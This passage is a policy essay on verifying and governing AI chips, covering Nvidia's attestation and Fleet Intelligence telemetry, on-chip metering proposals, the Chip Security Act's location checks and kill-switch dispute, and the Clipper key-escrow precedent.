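Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists everything a check's result can contain. The result shows whether the random number matched, the certificates were valid and the hashes agreed with the reference values. It also gives the chip's model, identifier and firmware versions, and shows whether secure boot was on and debugging was off. A pass is therefore good evidence that a chip certified by Nvidia has just responded and is running firmware that Nvidia published. No entry covers where the chip is, who owns it or what work it has done. Alpay and Alpay also point out that Nvidia's attestation does not address the machine's location.

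The check also omits the driver. In *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, a user reports loading a modified driver and is surprised that the chip still passed. A reply explains that the chip signs measurements of the firmware that the driver loads onto it, but that Nvidia's attestation "does not check the kernel driver directly". A customer who wants to check the driver has to use the separate attestation of the server's general-purpose processor.

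Even for the firmware, a hash shows which version is running but not what that version does. Nvidia keeps most of the relevant firmware closed, so a match shows only that the chip has the same firmware as other chips that pass with that version. This could still help the owner detect a special version made for one customer, because its hashes would either fail the comparison or need their own reference values, which might show up in the public list. However, the check still relies on Nvidia, because Nvidia also supplies the code that takes the measurements.

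### One company as the root of trust

A root of trust is whatever people must accept as sound before they can believe anything built on it. Within the chip, it is the fused key and the permanent start-up code, while for the verifier and the owner, it is Nvidia. The verifier relies on Nvidia to certify only real chips, protect the private key behind the root certificate and publish correct reference values. The owner relies on Nvidia to supply firmware that does no more than the company has described.

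Using another company's verifier does little to reduce dependence on Nvidia. Intel's attestation service, for example, relies on Nvidia's remote verifier to check the Nvidia chip. Customers can also run Nvidia's verification software locally, but the standard process still fetches reference values and revocation notices from Nvidia. Each revocation query can also show Nvidia which certificate someone is checking and when, which anonymous attestation on earlier chips tried to prevent. A further difficulty for Chinese or European owners is that Nvidia must obey American law.

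The verifier also depends on the hardware's keys staying secret. In 2025, researchers with physical access to the machines undermined attestation on commercial trusted execution environments. The vendors say such attacks lie outside their threat models, the sets of attacks they design their products to resist. According to Gu and colleagues, the threat model for Nvidia's chips covers an attacker who controls the server's software and can pull the chip out of its slot, but it similarly excludes sophisticated physical attacks.

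That boundary makes sense for the hospital, which mainly fears a curious administrator or an intruder in the cloud company's network. The company would risk its business if it dismantled servers to read a customer's files. In export control, the suspect is the chip's owner, who keeps the chip for years and may have help from government laboratories. A product can therefore work as advertised for cloud customers and still give an export agency weak evidence. Ansari considers the gap between commercial attestation and a version that could resist a state with physical access to be substantial but narrowing.

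### Measuring what a chip does

Rules about AI training would require evidence of use, such as how many operations a chip performed, how many chips worked together, or whether the work was AI training at all. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) lists five sources for this evidence: the chip's memory, the instructions sent to it, its network traffic, its performance counters and its power use. The choice matters to the owner because a power reading reveals the rough level of activity, while direct access to memory could reveal the model's design and let a verifier take snapshots of the work.

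The least intrusive method is to measure how long the chips were running, but this gives a very loose estimate of how much computation they did. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a chip's utilisation, the share of its top speed that it achieves, can be anywhere from below 1% to around 90%. If 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second, run for 30 days at 90% utilisation, they perform about 2.3 × 10^25 operations, more than twice the EU's threshold of 10^25. At 1% they perform about 2.6 × 10^23, far below the threshold. They reach it at about 39%, so a verifier who knows only the running time can't tell whether they crossed it.

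Performance counters could narrow this range. The H100's counters also cover instructions and traffic between chips. A regulator could use a licence to set a maximum for each counter. But even an accurate count needs a rule about what to include. Chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of an operator who declares 10^25 operations when the chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. The declared figure may be a fair measure of the model's training, but it is a third lower than the counter's total.

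The number of chips working together is also hard to determine. Ansari discusses a proposal to limit each chip to less than one gigabyte per second of traffic with chips outside an approved group. No existing chip enforces such a limit, and it may not remain effective, because start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. If chips in different countries can work on the same model, a report from one data centre may cover only part of the cluster.

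Recognising AI training looks easier, at least when nobody hides it. Ansari cites classifiers that identified training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, using signals such as power, network traffic and processor activity. Nobody has systematically tested them against an owner who disguises the work. Power alone is a poor guide, since a climate simulation can also run many chips hard for weeks, and no published study gives the false alarm rate.

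A trusted execution environment might allow more private reports. The verifier and the owner could agree on a program that examines a training run and releases only the answer to a question, such as whether the run exceeded a threshold. The attestation would show that this program produced the answer. Ansari lists this as a possible use, but also cites an assessment that detailed verification of workloads is "currently not possible without directly observing customer code or data".

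*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) proposes a method that needs no trusted hardware. The verifier gives the chip timed problems, some of which require it to keep a set of data in memory. If the chip has moved the data elsewhere, it takes longer to answer. The owner doesn't have to accept a secret key or a closed reporting function, but the tests could interrupt legitimate work. The paper also lists detecting other workloads on a shared chip as a possible use, which would leak information about customers' activity when a cloud company runs several customers on one chip.

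### Why metering is still at the research stage

Ansari classes on-chip metering as "requires R&D", meaning that it is technically plausible but has no working prototype. Of the three main designs, the cheapest adapts the existing counters, though these are weak against someone determined to cheat. Another passes the chip's data through a separate processor in a tamper-proof enclosure, but nobody has yet published how much this would reduce speed.

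The remaining design scatters thousands of small security blocks across the chip. Each block holds its own offline licence and stops an essential part of the chip when the licence runs out. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would need at most 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. The chip has room for these blocks, but they are difficult to protect because they lie exposed all over it, with no single boundary around them.

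Time is another obstacle. Ansari adds four years to CNAS's estimate of the engineering time, because the meters would not cover most computing power until new chips had replaced enough of the old ones. In the meantime, Ansari suggests using the existing counters for domestic rules where cloud companies cooperate, and reserving the enclosed processor for international agreements.

### What Fleet Intelligence collects

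Nvidia already collects a good deal of usage data through Fleet Intelligence, a tool it announced in December 2025 to help data-centre operators monitor the health of their chips. Converge Digest reported that the tool became generally available in May 2026 at no cost. The operator installs a program called an agent on each server. The agent sends data from the chips and the rest of the server to a cloud service that Nvidia runs.

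According to Nvidia's *Data Collection Rationale*, the agent identifies each server by its name, network addresses and a permanent identifier, and each chip by its serial number. It reports how busy the chip is, how much memory and power it uses, and how much data it exchanges with its neighbours. It also records how often the chip's tensor cores, the circuits that do most of the arithmetic in AI, are active, with separate figures for different number formats. Nvidia explains that the figures for one format are useful for studying models in everyday use, and those for another for studying both training and use.

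These are much the same signals that the classifiers in Ansari's review used to recognise training, so Nvidia could probably make a fair guess at what kind of work a customer is doing, even though the list does not include the customer's code, data or models. By default, the agent exports data every minute, or more than 500,000 times a year per server, according to Nvidia's *Configuration*, and the service keeps the data for 365 days, according to Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide*.

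The data accurately records how an honest owner uses a chip, but it is weak evidence against an owner who cheats. Nvidia's *Architecture* shows that the agent gets its readings through the driver and other software on the owner's server. The chip's signed attestation report contains none of these readings, and the firmware check does not cover the driver. An owner who altered the driver or the agent could therefore send false figures while the chip continued to pass attestation.

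Fleet Intelligence also runs attestation, once a day by default. The agent collects the signed report and sends it to Nvidia's remote verifier, which returns a pass or a fail. Nvidia supports this only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin, its newer generations of chips. For the Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, the service monitors chips without attestation, so it must rely on the serial numbers that the owner's software reports.

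### Is location among the data?

The published list contains no coordinates, but some items on it suggest where the server is. The clearest is the public network address. The time of the server's last start may also help, because Nvidia's example includes the UTC offset, which would narrow the location to time zones with that offset if the owner has set the clock to local time.

The dashboard also groups servers into "compute zones", such as data centres, states or countries. The user guide shows that a server's zone is unassigned until the customer chooses one, so a smuggler could assign a server in Shenzhen to a zone called Malaysia. But when Nvidia first described these zones, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* concluded that the software could detect where chips were, and TechSpot reported that it would show their physical location.

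Nvidia's new requirement for foreign cloud companies seems to involve more than these labels. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that Fleet Intelligence uses communications latency and server data to judge whether chips are where they should be. Latency is not in the published list and need not be, because Nvidia's service can time an exchange from its own end. An owner who reads all of the agent's code and inspects every message will find no location field, but Nvidia could still be estimating the location.

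The accuracy of the location estimate depends on what Nvidia times. The owner can configure the agent to send its traffic through another machine, so timing an ordinary connection might locate only that machine. Locating the chip itself would still require a ping-based check with a signed reply.

### Who can check Nvidia's claims

In the December 2025 announcement, Nvidia described Fleet Intelligence as opt-in and read-only, and promised to publish the agent's source code. It also said that its chips "do not have hardware tracking technology, kill switches and backdoors". An owner can check some of these claims much more easily than others.

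| Claim | What the owner can check | What depends on Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Opt-in | Whether the agent is installed and connected | Whether a company can refuse it and still do business with Nvidia |
| Open-source agent | The code and the data that leaves the server | What the cloud service works out, keeps and passes on |
| Read-only | What the installed version of the agent does | Later versions, and what the chip's firmware can do |
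| No tracking hardware, kill switch or backdoor | Very little | The circuits, the closed firmware and every future update |

The claim that the tool is opt-in stopped being true in less than a year for the foreign cloud companies that must now use it. Nvidia said the requirement was meant to combat possible smuggling and diversion, Martin (2026) reported in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* describes a similar condition there, under which cloud companies must join a monitoring programme to qualify as official partners. Nvidia did not need to alter any chips to make this change. According to Nvidia's *Usage*, the agent still has a command that disconnects it from the service and settings that turn off attestation or leave out the usage figures. But a company that needs Nvidia's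 approval can use these only as far as Nvidia allows.

The claim about open source is much stronger. Nvidia (2026) publishes the agent under a licence that lets anyone read, change and reuse the code. An owner can build the program from that code and run it in an offline mode that writes the data to local files. The owner can also watch the agent's outgoing connections, and Nvidia's *Troubleshooting* names their destination. If a new version began collecting the names of customers' files, a careful owner could find this in the code before installing it. But the owner cannot see what happens to the data in Nvidia's cloud. The company says it will use "anonymous signals" from all its customers to predict faults, and customers have to take its word for how it makes the signals anonymous.

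"Read-only" describes the agent, which collects data and does not change the server's settings. Tom's Hardware inferred from Nvidia's description that the company could not switch off chips it found in China. The agent's code can support only the narrower conclusion that the agent cannot switch them off. A chip could still respond to a command that arrived some other way, so whether Nvidia could switch it off depends on the firmware and the circuits.

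Gu and colleagues scanned about 4.2 million positions in the control registers of Nvidia's H100 chip, the small stores that hold its settings and status. With the chip in its protected mode, 1,042 positions returned a nonzero value. Nvidia had not published what most registers do, and the researchers called on the company to explain the ones that remained visible. The scan is not evidence of a kill switch or a backdoor, but it shows why a customer with the chip on a laboratory bench still can't confirm Nvidia's statement that it has neither.

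### What a signed update can change

Even if Nvidia's statement is entirely true today, it describes only the present circuits and firmware. Much of the chip's firmware comes with the driver, which loads it onto the chip at start-up, and the chip accepts any version with a valid Nvidia signature. Gu and colleagues found that this firmware starts the chip and manages its resources. A later version could therefore prevent the chip from starting without a licence, or slow it down, with no change to the circuits. It could also collect and report information that the old version ignored.

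Some functions would need hardware, such as a satellite receiver, that a firmware update cannot add. The absence of that hardware is a built-in limit, provided that someone can inspect the chip to confirm it. If a function is missing only from the firmware, its absence is a policy promise about which updates Nvidia will sign, and about what a government may order it to sign.

Attestation helps the owner notice that firmware has changed, because new firmware has new hashes, but the hashes don't show what changed. To find out, independent experts would need the source code and a way to confirm that it produces the firmware on the chip. Attestation is more useful to the verifier, because an owner who removed an unwanted function from the firmware would fail the check.

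The owner installs the driver and can keep an old version, which the design proposed by CNAS would have prevented. But reference values also carry certificates, and if Nvidia revokes the certificate for an old version, chips running that version no longer pass attestation. Nvidia says that the checks in Fleet Intelligence ensure that every chip's configuration is "untampered with and up to date". An owner who has to pass these checks may therefore have to update the driver.

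Nvidia can also revoke certificates in the chain that identifies a chip. The format of its attestation results includes a warning for certificates on hold. A chip without a valid certificate would still run, but customers who insist on attestation would refuse to send it their data. A company that rents chips to hospitals or banks could then lose much of its income from an affected chip, even if Nvidia is right that the hardware has no kill switch.

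## The Chip Security Act and the charge of surveillance

Nvidia's location checks depend on its own business terms, which the company can tighten or drop. The Chip Security Act, a bill close to passage in the US Congress, would put such checks into law by making the Commerce Department require some way to tell whether an exported AI chip has been smuggled to China or another restricted country. Chinese regulators suspect back doors, and Nvidia has warned against building kill switches into chips. The bill's text resolves much of this dispute, but not all of it.

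### How many chips reach China

A CNAS report of June 2025, *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because researchers have to infer the number from court cases, press reports and traders' offers, and they can't tell how much smuggling left no trace. The Financial Times reported a month later that at least $1 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China in three months. If each chip cost about $50,000 with its share of the server, that would be 20,000 chips, or 80,000 a year at the same pace, which is within the CNAS range but does little to narrow it.

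Uncertainty about how many chips are smuggled matters less than one might expect in judging whether location checks are worth their cost. Landmark servers would cost up to $12.5 million a year by Avellar and Grunewald's figures. If the checks stopped all smuggling, that would be about $90 per smuggled chip at the CNAS median and $1,250 at the low estimate. If they stopped only one smuggled chip in ten, the cost at the low estimate would be $12,500 per chip stopped, still less than the price of a high-end chip. These figures exclude compliance spending by exporters and chip owners, which could be much larger.

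There is now strong evidence that smuggling happens. In March 2026, US prosecutors indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). On 3 December, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that computers containing the company's chips were being smuggled.

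Much of that hearing concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer that US investigators suspect of diverting chips to China. Megaspeed and Nvidia both deny wrongdoing. According to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026), Huang testified that Nvidia grew suspicious when Megaspeed refused to let Nvidia staff inspect servers still in their boxes. An inspector with the right to open the boxes would have helped, but timing signals would not have, because a boxed server is switched off.

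Neither method would catch a Chinese company that rents chips over the internet. The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, complained of reports that Chinese developers were using advanced American chips this way in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, according to *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026). Those chips are where their owners say they are, so they would pass any location check.

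### The bill's route through Congress

The U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) dates from 8 May 2025. Bill Huizenga, a Republican from Michigan, introduced a House version the same month with seven original cosponsors from both parties. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a substitute text on 26 March 2026. The Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act* reports a vote of 42 to 0, but Bloomberg Government reported a voice vote. The committee's chairman, Brian Mast, argued in its *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) that a country exporting advanced chips needs confidence that they won't reach the Chinese military.

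Supporters then sought to attach the measure and two other export-control bills to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. One of the other bills would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-generation chips to China for at least 18 months, and the second would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. Scott endorsed all three on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). His was the last approval needed, since House and Senate leaders had already agreed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). As of 4 December, negotiators had not released the final text, so its wording may differ from the public drafts.

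The latest detailed draft is Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), offered on 28 June for the House's defence bill. The provisions below come from that draft unless otherwise noted.

### What counts as a chip security mechanism

Despite the name, a "chip security mechanism" need not involve the chip. The definition covers any security mechanism in software, firmware or hardware, and any physical one. It includes:

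- periodic audits or inventories at the place where the chip is supposed to be;
- periodic statements from an American company, its subsidiary or another entity that Commerce considers reliable, confirming that all the chips are accounted for;
- ping-based location verification through a trusted landmark server, using secure software or firmware;
- any other mechanism, or combination, that Commerce decides can show with significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chip.

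The bill uses "attestation" to mean a company's statement vouching for its stock of chips, not a cryptographic attestation. An American company may make such a statement only if it keeps continuous, secure control of the chips, including their repair and disposal.

Commerce chooses among these options and may vary its choice by region and company. An American cloud company with a data centre in Norway might only have to sign a statement twice a year, while a Malaysian start-up might have to answer pings every day. The rules cover data-centre chips that are exported or transferred abroad, and exempt chips inside the United States.

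Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random. An owner who knows the date can bring missing chips back, or borrow some, before the inspector arrives. The smuggler in the CNAS example fooled inspectors in much the same way. The draft allows Commerce to order surprise visits but does not require them.

### Who holds the data

Commerce may, but need not, keep a record of the covered chips, including each chip's location and current end-user. It may demand the information for this record from anyone involved in designing, making, selling, guarding, distributing or exporting the chips. If Commerce creates the record, the US government will hold a list of advanced American AI chips abroad and the companies that use them.

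The draft does not specify whether "location" in this list means a country or a street address, or whether the "end-user" of a rented chip is the cloud company or its customer. The provision names two things that the record should include but does not limit what else Commerce may add, how often it may update the entries or how long it may keep them. The draft also does not specify who would run the landmark servers, so a chipmaker, a contractor or Commerce itself could hold the raw timing data.

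The draft offers some protection by applying a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that keeps much export licensing information from public release. But the same section lets the Secretary of Commerce release that information in the national interest, and it does little for an owner worried about the US government itself.

Commerce must also consult privacy experts and explain how its rules will work in countries that require data to stay within their borders. These duties could lead to a careful system in which, for example, a landmark keeps only a yes or no, but they could equally lead to a central archive of every reply.

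### What someone must report

The final rule may require reports to BIS whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is not in a restricted country. Reports may also cover evidence of tampering, including attempts to disable or fool the mechanism.

The original bill required a report when a licence holder had credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had reached the wrong user or had been tampered with. Under the newer wording, a lack of proof is enough to require one. This matters a great deal when location is checked by signal timing, because a slow connection makes a chip that is in the right place look too far away. Commerce must allow reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism before a report is due. Even so, an owner near a restricted border who has not moved any chips could be reported to BIS because the nearest landmark is too far away to confirm their location.

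### How the bill changed

The three versions differ more than their shared name suggests. The March column in this table follows the passages that Rehman quotes.

| | May 2025 | March 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First requirement due | 180 days after enactment | One year | One year |
| What it must achieve | Location verification on the chip | Reliable detection of diversion, as far as practicable | Reliable detection of diversion, as far as Commerce's own report recommends |
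| Reports to BIS | Mandatory | Mandatory | Optional |
| First study of stronger mechanisms due | One year after enactment | Two years | Two years |
| If Commerce finds them appropriate | It must require them | It may require them | It may require them |

The earliest definition of a mechanism, in a text published by the House Select Committee on China, listed no examples. A later draft from the House Rules Committee added periodic on-site audits. Once audits and company statements counted as mechanisms, location verification on the chip became one option among several. Rehman suspects that industry pressure lengthened the deadlines. In nearly every row of the table, the bill now requires less of chipmakers than it did in 2025 and leaves more to Commerce. Officials with wide discretion can treat chip owners more leniently than the statute requires, or more harshly than anyone in Congress described.

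The June list of stronger mechanisms that Commerce had to study omits two items from the earlier list. One is *workload verification*, which means checking what kind of work a chip is doing. The other is methods of changing how a chip functions after someone has acquired it illegally, which would include switching it off.

The June draft still requires Commerce to examine ways to prevent tampering, along with "any other method" it thinks appropriate for preventing unauthorised "use, access, or exploitation" of chips. That wording easily covers workload verification. If the bill becomes law in December 2026, the first study is due by December 2028 and three more follow yearly. Commerce then has up to two years after a study to impose new mechanisms, so the last study could lead to a requirement as late as December 2033. Commerce must give priority to reducing confidentiality and cybersecurity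 risks when it develops these later rules, but that duty does not prohibit any particular mechanism.

### Kill switches and geofencing

A *kill switch* lets someone disable a chip remotely, and *geofencing* stops or restricts a chip's operation outside an approved area. Under the June draft, nothing in the section may be read "to direct the Secretary to" require either one. The same applies to mechanisms that would meaningfully weaken a chip's cybersecurity and to location checks that need physical changes to hardware.

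Supporters can fairly cite this passage as proof that the bill does not require kill switches, but the passage does not ban them either. A ban would read "the Secretary may not require", while this wording only rules out reading the bill as a requirement. The same list preserves Commerce's other enforcement powers under the 2018 Act. If officials later decided that geofencing was an appropriate stronger mechanism, a chipmaker could argue in court that Congress had plainly disfavoured it, and might well win. But the chipmaker would have to rely on what Congress meant, because the bill contains no explicit prohibition.

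The bill also lets Commerce waive any requirement if it finds that the mechanisms place an undue burden on American competitiveness, conflict with national security interests and cannot be offset with its existing powers against foreign rivals. Commerce must give Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative analysis. The waiver protects American chipmakers, and a foreign owner who objected to surveillance would have no right to invoke it.

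### Which limits would hold

Few of the limits on this system are in the hardware.

| Limit | What holds it in place | What could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Chips inside the US are exempt | The bill | A later law |
| The bill does not order kill switches | The bill | A later law, or perhaps a Commerce rule |
| The government's record covers location and end-user | Commerce's choice | A Commerce decision to add more |
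| Pings show only a rough location | The number and position of landmarks | More landmarks |
| A ping reply contains nothing about the owner's models | Firmware and software | An update |
| A chip without a satellite receiver cannot report satellite coordinates | Construction | New hardware |
| An audit collects nothing between visits | No link between the chip and the auditor | A different mechanism |

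Of the limits here, only the lack of a receiver would still hold for chips already sold after a hostile change in the law. Even without a receiver, though, enough nearby landmarks could locate a data centre.

Audits leave the owner with more control than a location function in firmware does. An inspector may see more of a building than a ping would reveal, including racks, cooling and other customers' equipment, but the owner controls access to the building, and no reporting function remains on the chip after the inspector leaves. If Congress repealed the law, the audits would stop, but a location function in firmware would stay until someone removed it, which the owner couldn't do without Nvidia's signature.

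### The argument over back doors

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia on 31 July 2025 to explain alleged back-door risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to stay within American export limits. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips and American experts' statements that tracking and remote-shutdown technology was mature. It published no technical evidence that the H20 contained such technology.

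The bill is poor evidence for that accusation. Congress had not passed it, and a proposal to require location checks suggests, if anything, that its sponsors did not think chips already performed them. The complaint has more substance as a worry about later chips. The first requirement applies to covered chips exported to any foreign country, with no exception for lawful sales to China. The US still allows Nvidia's H200 into China case by case, so a Chinese company with a licensed H200 could one day have to prove the chip's location to a system answerable to the US government. By July 2026, when the three bills were moving into the defence package, Beijing was also attacking them as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

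Nvidia responded to both the Chinese regulator and the American lawmakers in a post of 5 August 2025, "No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware." Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that its chips do not and should not have kill switches or back doors. He argued that a deliberate weakness would give hackers and hostile states a single point to attack. He cited the Clipper chip, a 1990s encryption chip designed so that the US government could obtain its keys, and distinguished hardware back doors from optional software that users control, such as a feature for finding a lost phone.

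The post's argument against kill switches is sound. A secret that can disable every chip of one model would be among the most valuable things an attacker could steal, whatever its holder promised. But the June draft does not demand a kill switch, and verifying location by ping does not let anyone control the chip. It could run through software much like the kind the post accepts, except that an owner could not decline it. The slogan's claim that today's chips contain none of these things may well be true, but customers have to take it on trust.

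The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, replied that the bill does not create a new Clipper chip. The Center is right on the central comparison, because a government with Clipper's keys could decrypt what people said, whereas the key in a location check only signs the chip's replies. Someone who stole that key could impersonate the chip but could not read the files on it. The Center is less convincing about what might follow. A chip owner abroad would still depend on closed firmware from a company under American law, and the catch-all in the June draft could lead to mechanisms that examine how a chip is used, which is closer to the content of the owner's work than location is.

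The bill is also mostly about companies and their equipment, whereas "surveillance" suggests watching people. It excludes chips not designed or marketed for data centres, so it would not cover a gaming card in a private home. The stronger version of the charge concerns commercial and strategic information. A list of where every advanced chip is and who uses it would reveal a good deal about another country's AI industry, and would be valuable to any state whose spies managed to copy it.

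### Can chipmakers do it?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsored the bill, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had told him in technical discussions that the company could implement the measures. He described their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports his account, summarising an interview in MIT Technology Review.

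This is one lawmaker's recollection of private talks, and that lawmaker wants the bill to pass. Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment. It is also unclear which measures the representatives had in mind, since inspections or company statements, which need no new technology, could satisfy the bill. The account is more believable because Nvidia made Fleet Intelligence compulsory for foreign cloud companies less than three weeks after the interview, which it would hardly have done if it thought location checks were impossible.

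The association's objection is partly right. Nobody has run location checks across millions of chips whose owners were trying to defeat them, so "untested" is fair for a system that has to withstand smugglers. "Infeasible" is much harder to defend, given the early version that worked on the H100 and CSET's favourable assessment of timing. The bill requires only techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" when it becomes law, and if pings failed completely, Commerce could fall back on audits. Chipmakers can probably get chips to answer pings without much trouble. Protecting the signing key from a well-equipped owner is more difficult, and an "of course" in a meeting is little evidence that it can be done.

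### Foster's stricter plan

Foster, a cosponsor of the Chip Security Act, also plans a stricter bill that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU, the type of chip that Nvidia sells for AI. His plan is a strong example of what the Act's critics fear, which is that rules about where chips are located will lead to rules about whether they may run.

Foster has advocated the plan openly from the beginning, so it does not show that the location law is a disguise. Reuters reported in May 2025 that he wanted rules for tracking chips and for preventing unlicensed ones from starting up. The plan also does not show that the second step follows from the first. Congress then took up the tracking but left out the start-up lock, and by June 2026 the draft explicitly did not require kill switches, which is one piece of evidence that legislators can accept part of an idea and reject the rest.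 An operating licence would need a new vote, or at least a contested reading of Commerce's powers, and one member's plan is far from having majority support.

The first law would already have put in place much of what a licensing scheme needs. A licensing authority needs to know which chips exist and who has them, and Commerce's record could supply that. It needs a way to identify each chip remotely, and ping-based verification depends on a key that does this. It also needs owners who are used to installing the required software. The only missing piece would then be firmware that refuses to work without a valid licence, which Nvidia could deliver as a signed update. If Commerce had relied on audits instead, the licensing authority would have the list of chips but would need to build the rest.

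Smaller expansions already have supporters. Rehman wants the record of chips and users to be compulsory, partly because it could help verify a future treaty on AI. That may be a good use for the record, but an owner who accepted it as a way to catch smugglers never agreed to its use for verifying a treaty.

Pressure to monitor how chips are used may outweigh Foster's plan. Faisal reports that the Blackwell sales ban in the same defence package also targets Chinese companies that rent advanced chips in other countries. A landmark in Singapore can confirm that a server is in Malaysia, but not whether its customer is in Kuala Lumpur or Beijing. Governments could enforce a rule on such rentals by making cloud companies check their customers' identities, as banks do. Enforcing it through the chip would require evidence of who was using the chip and for what, and the June draft already lets Commerce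 study ways to get that evidence.

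## Earlier chips accused of enabling surveillance

The US government and chipmakers gave similar assurances long before Congress considered location checks. In 1993 the government offered the public a chip called Clipper, which encrypted phone calls but let the authorities decrypt them, and promised to do so only with legal authority. In 1999 Intel responded to complaints about a serial number in its Pentium III processor by letting users turn the number off. The makers of the Trusted Platform Module, a security chip now found in most new PCs, also relied on a promise at first, but cryptographers later replaced that promise with a mathematical proof.

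### Clipper and the two escrow agents

In the early 1990s, American companies could sell strong encryption at home but needed a licence to export it, and the government would not license encryption that it could not break. According to Matt Blaze's *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011), AT&T announced a device for encrypting telephone calls in 1992, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, hurriedly designed an alternative that police could wiretap. Officials persuaded AT&T to use it, and in return the government agreed to buy a large number of the new devices at over $1,000 each. AT&T recalled the old ones.

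The new system relied on *key escrow*, in which a third party keeps a copy of a key. A separate session key encrypted each call. Before the conversation could start, each Clipper chip had to send the other a 128-bit block called the Law Enforcement Access Field. The block held the chip's 32-bit serial number, the 80-bit session key and a 16-bit checksum, a short number for detecting invalid blocks. The chip encrypted the session key with its own permanent *unit key*, then encrypted the whole block with a *family key* common to all Clipper chips.

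To listen to a call, the police would take four steps:

1. They record the encrypted call and the access field.
2. They decrypt the field with the family key and read the chip's serial number.
3. They send the serial number to two escrow agents, and each agent returns its share of the unit key.
4. They combine the shares into the unit key, use it to decrypt the session key, and use the session key to decrypt the call.

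The key has a 1 wherever the two shares differ and a 0 wherever they match. If one agent holds 0110 and the other holds 1101, the key is 1011. An agent with only 0110 can't rule out any of the 16 possible four-bit keys, because each corresponds to a share the other agent might hold. The design therefore prevented either agent from decrypting anything alone.

It was also the only such limit on the government, and a weak one, because both agents were government bodies: the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and a division of the Treasury. The chip could not check for a court order, so the agents had to. Once released, a unit key could decrypt every recorded call the chip had ever made, including calls outside the period a judge had approved. Anyone with the family key and a wiretap could read the serial numbers without the agents' involvement and see which chips were in contact.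 Most of the limits on the access built into the chip were therefore policy promises.

### What the invited experts could check

The cipher that encrypted the calls, Skipjack, was secret, and critics asked why anyone should trust it. The government therefore invited outside experts to study it and report publicly. *SKIPJACK Review Interim Report* (Brickell, Denning and colleagues, 1993) found no significant risk that anyone could break the cipher by a shortcut. Trying every key would also be impractical for decades. Skipjack's keys were 24 bits longer than those of DES, the standard cipher of the time, so there were 2^24, or about 17 million, times as many to try. If the cost of computing halves every 18 months, each extra bit adds 18 months of protection, so the cost of breaking Skipjack would take 36 years to fall to the 1993 cost of breaking DES.

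The five reviewers met for two three-day sessions. They acknowledged that they could not match the scale of the NSA's own evaluation, so they mainly reviewed how the agency had done it and ran some additional tests on an NSA supercomputer with help from NSA staff. Everyone else had to trust the panel's result, and one of the five was working on AT&T's Clipper device at the time.

Even if the panel was right, its report did not address the main objection to Clipper, which was that the government would hold the keys. A strong cipher does not protect a call from someone who has the key. The panel put off assessing the escrow system because parts of it were still being designed.

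They also explained that Skipjack had to stay secret because publishing it would expose classified design techniques and let people build compatible devices without a working access field. The strength of the encryption, they concluded, did not depend on secrecy, so secrecy protected the government's access to calls rather than the callers.

### Blaze's finding and the end of Clipper

In 1994 Blaze, then a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, studied how a chip checked that an access field it received was genuine. The receiving chip did not have the sender's unit key, so it could not test whether the encrypted session key inside the field was real. It had to rely on the field's 16-bit checksum, which has only 65,536 possible values. By trial and error, a sender could find a false field that the receiving chip would accept but that would be useless to a wiretapper, and so use the NSA's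 strong cipher without the escrow.

The finding made the front page of the New York Times. It was a problem for the police, but it did little to protect ordinary callers, whose calls would still carry a genuine access field unless they took the trouble to forge one. NIST (1994) replied that the technology met its basic design objective and that its use was strictly voluntary. The administration had said the previous August, in answers published by the digital-rights group EFF, that it would not propose new laws to limit encryption. That was also a policy promise, though no such law followed.

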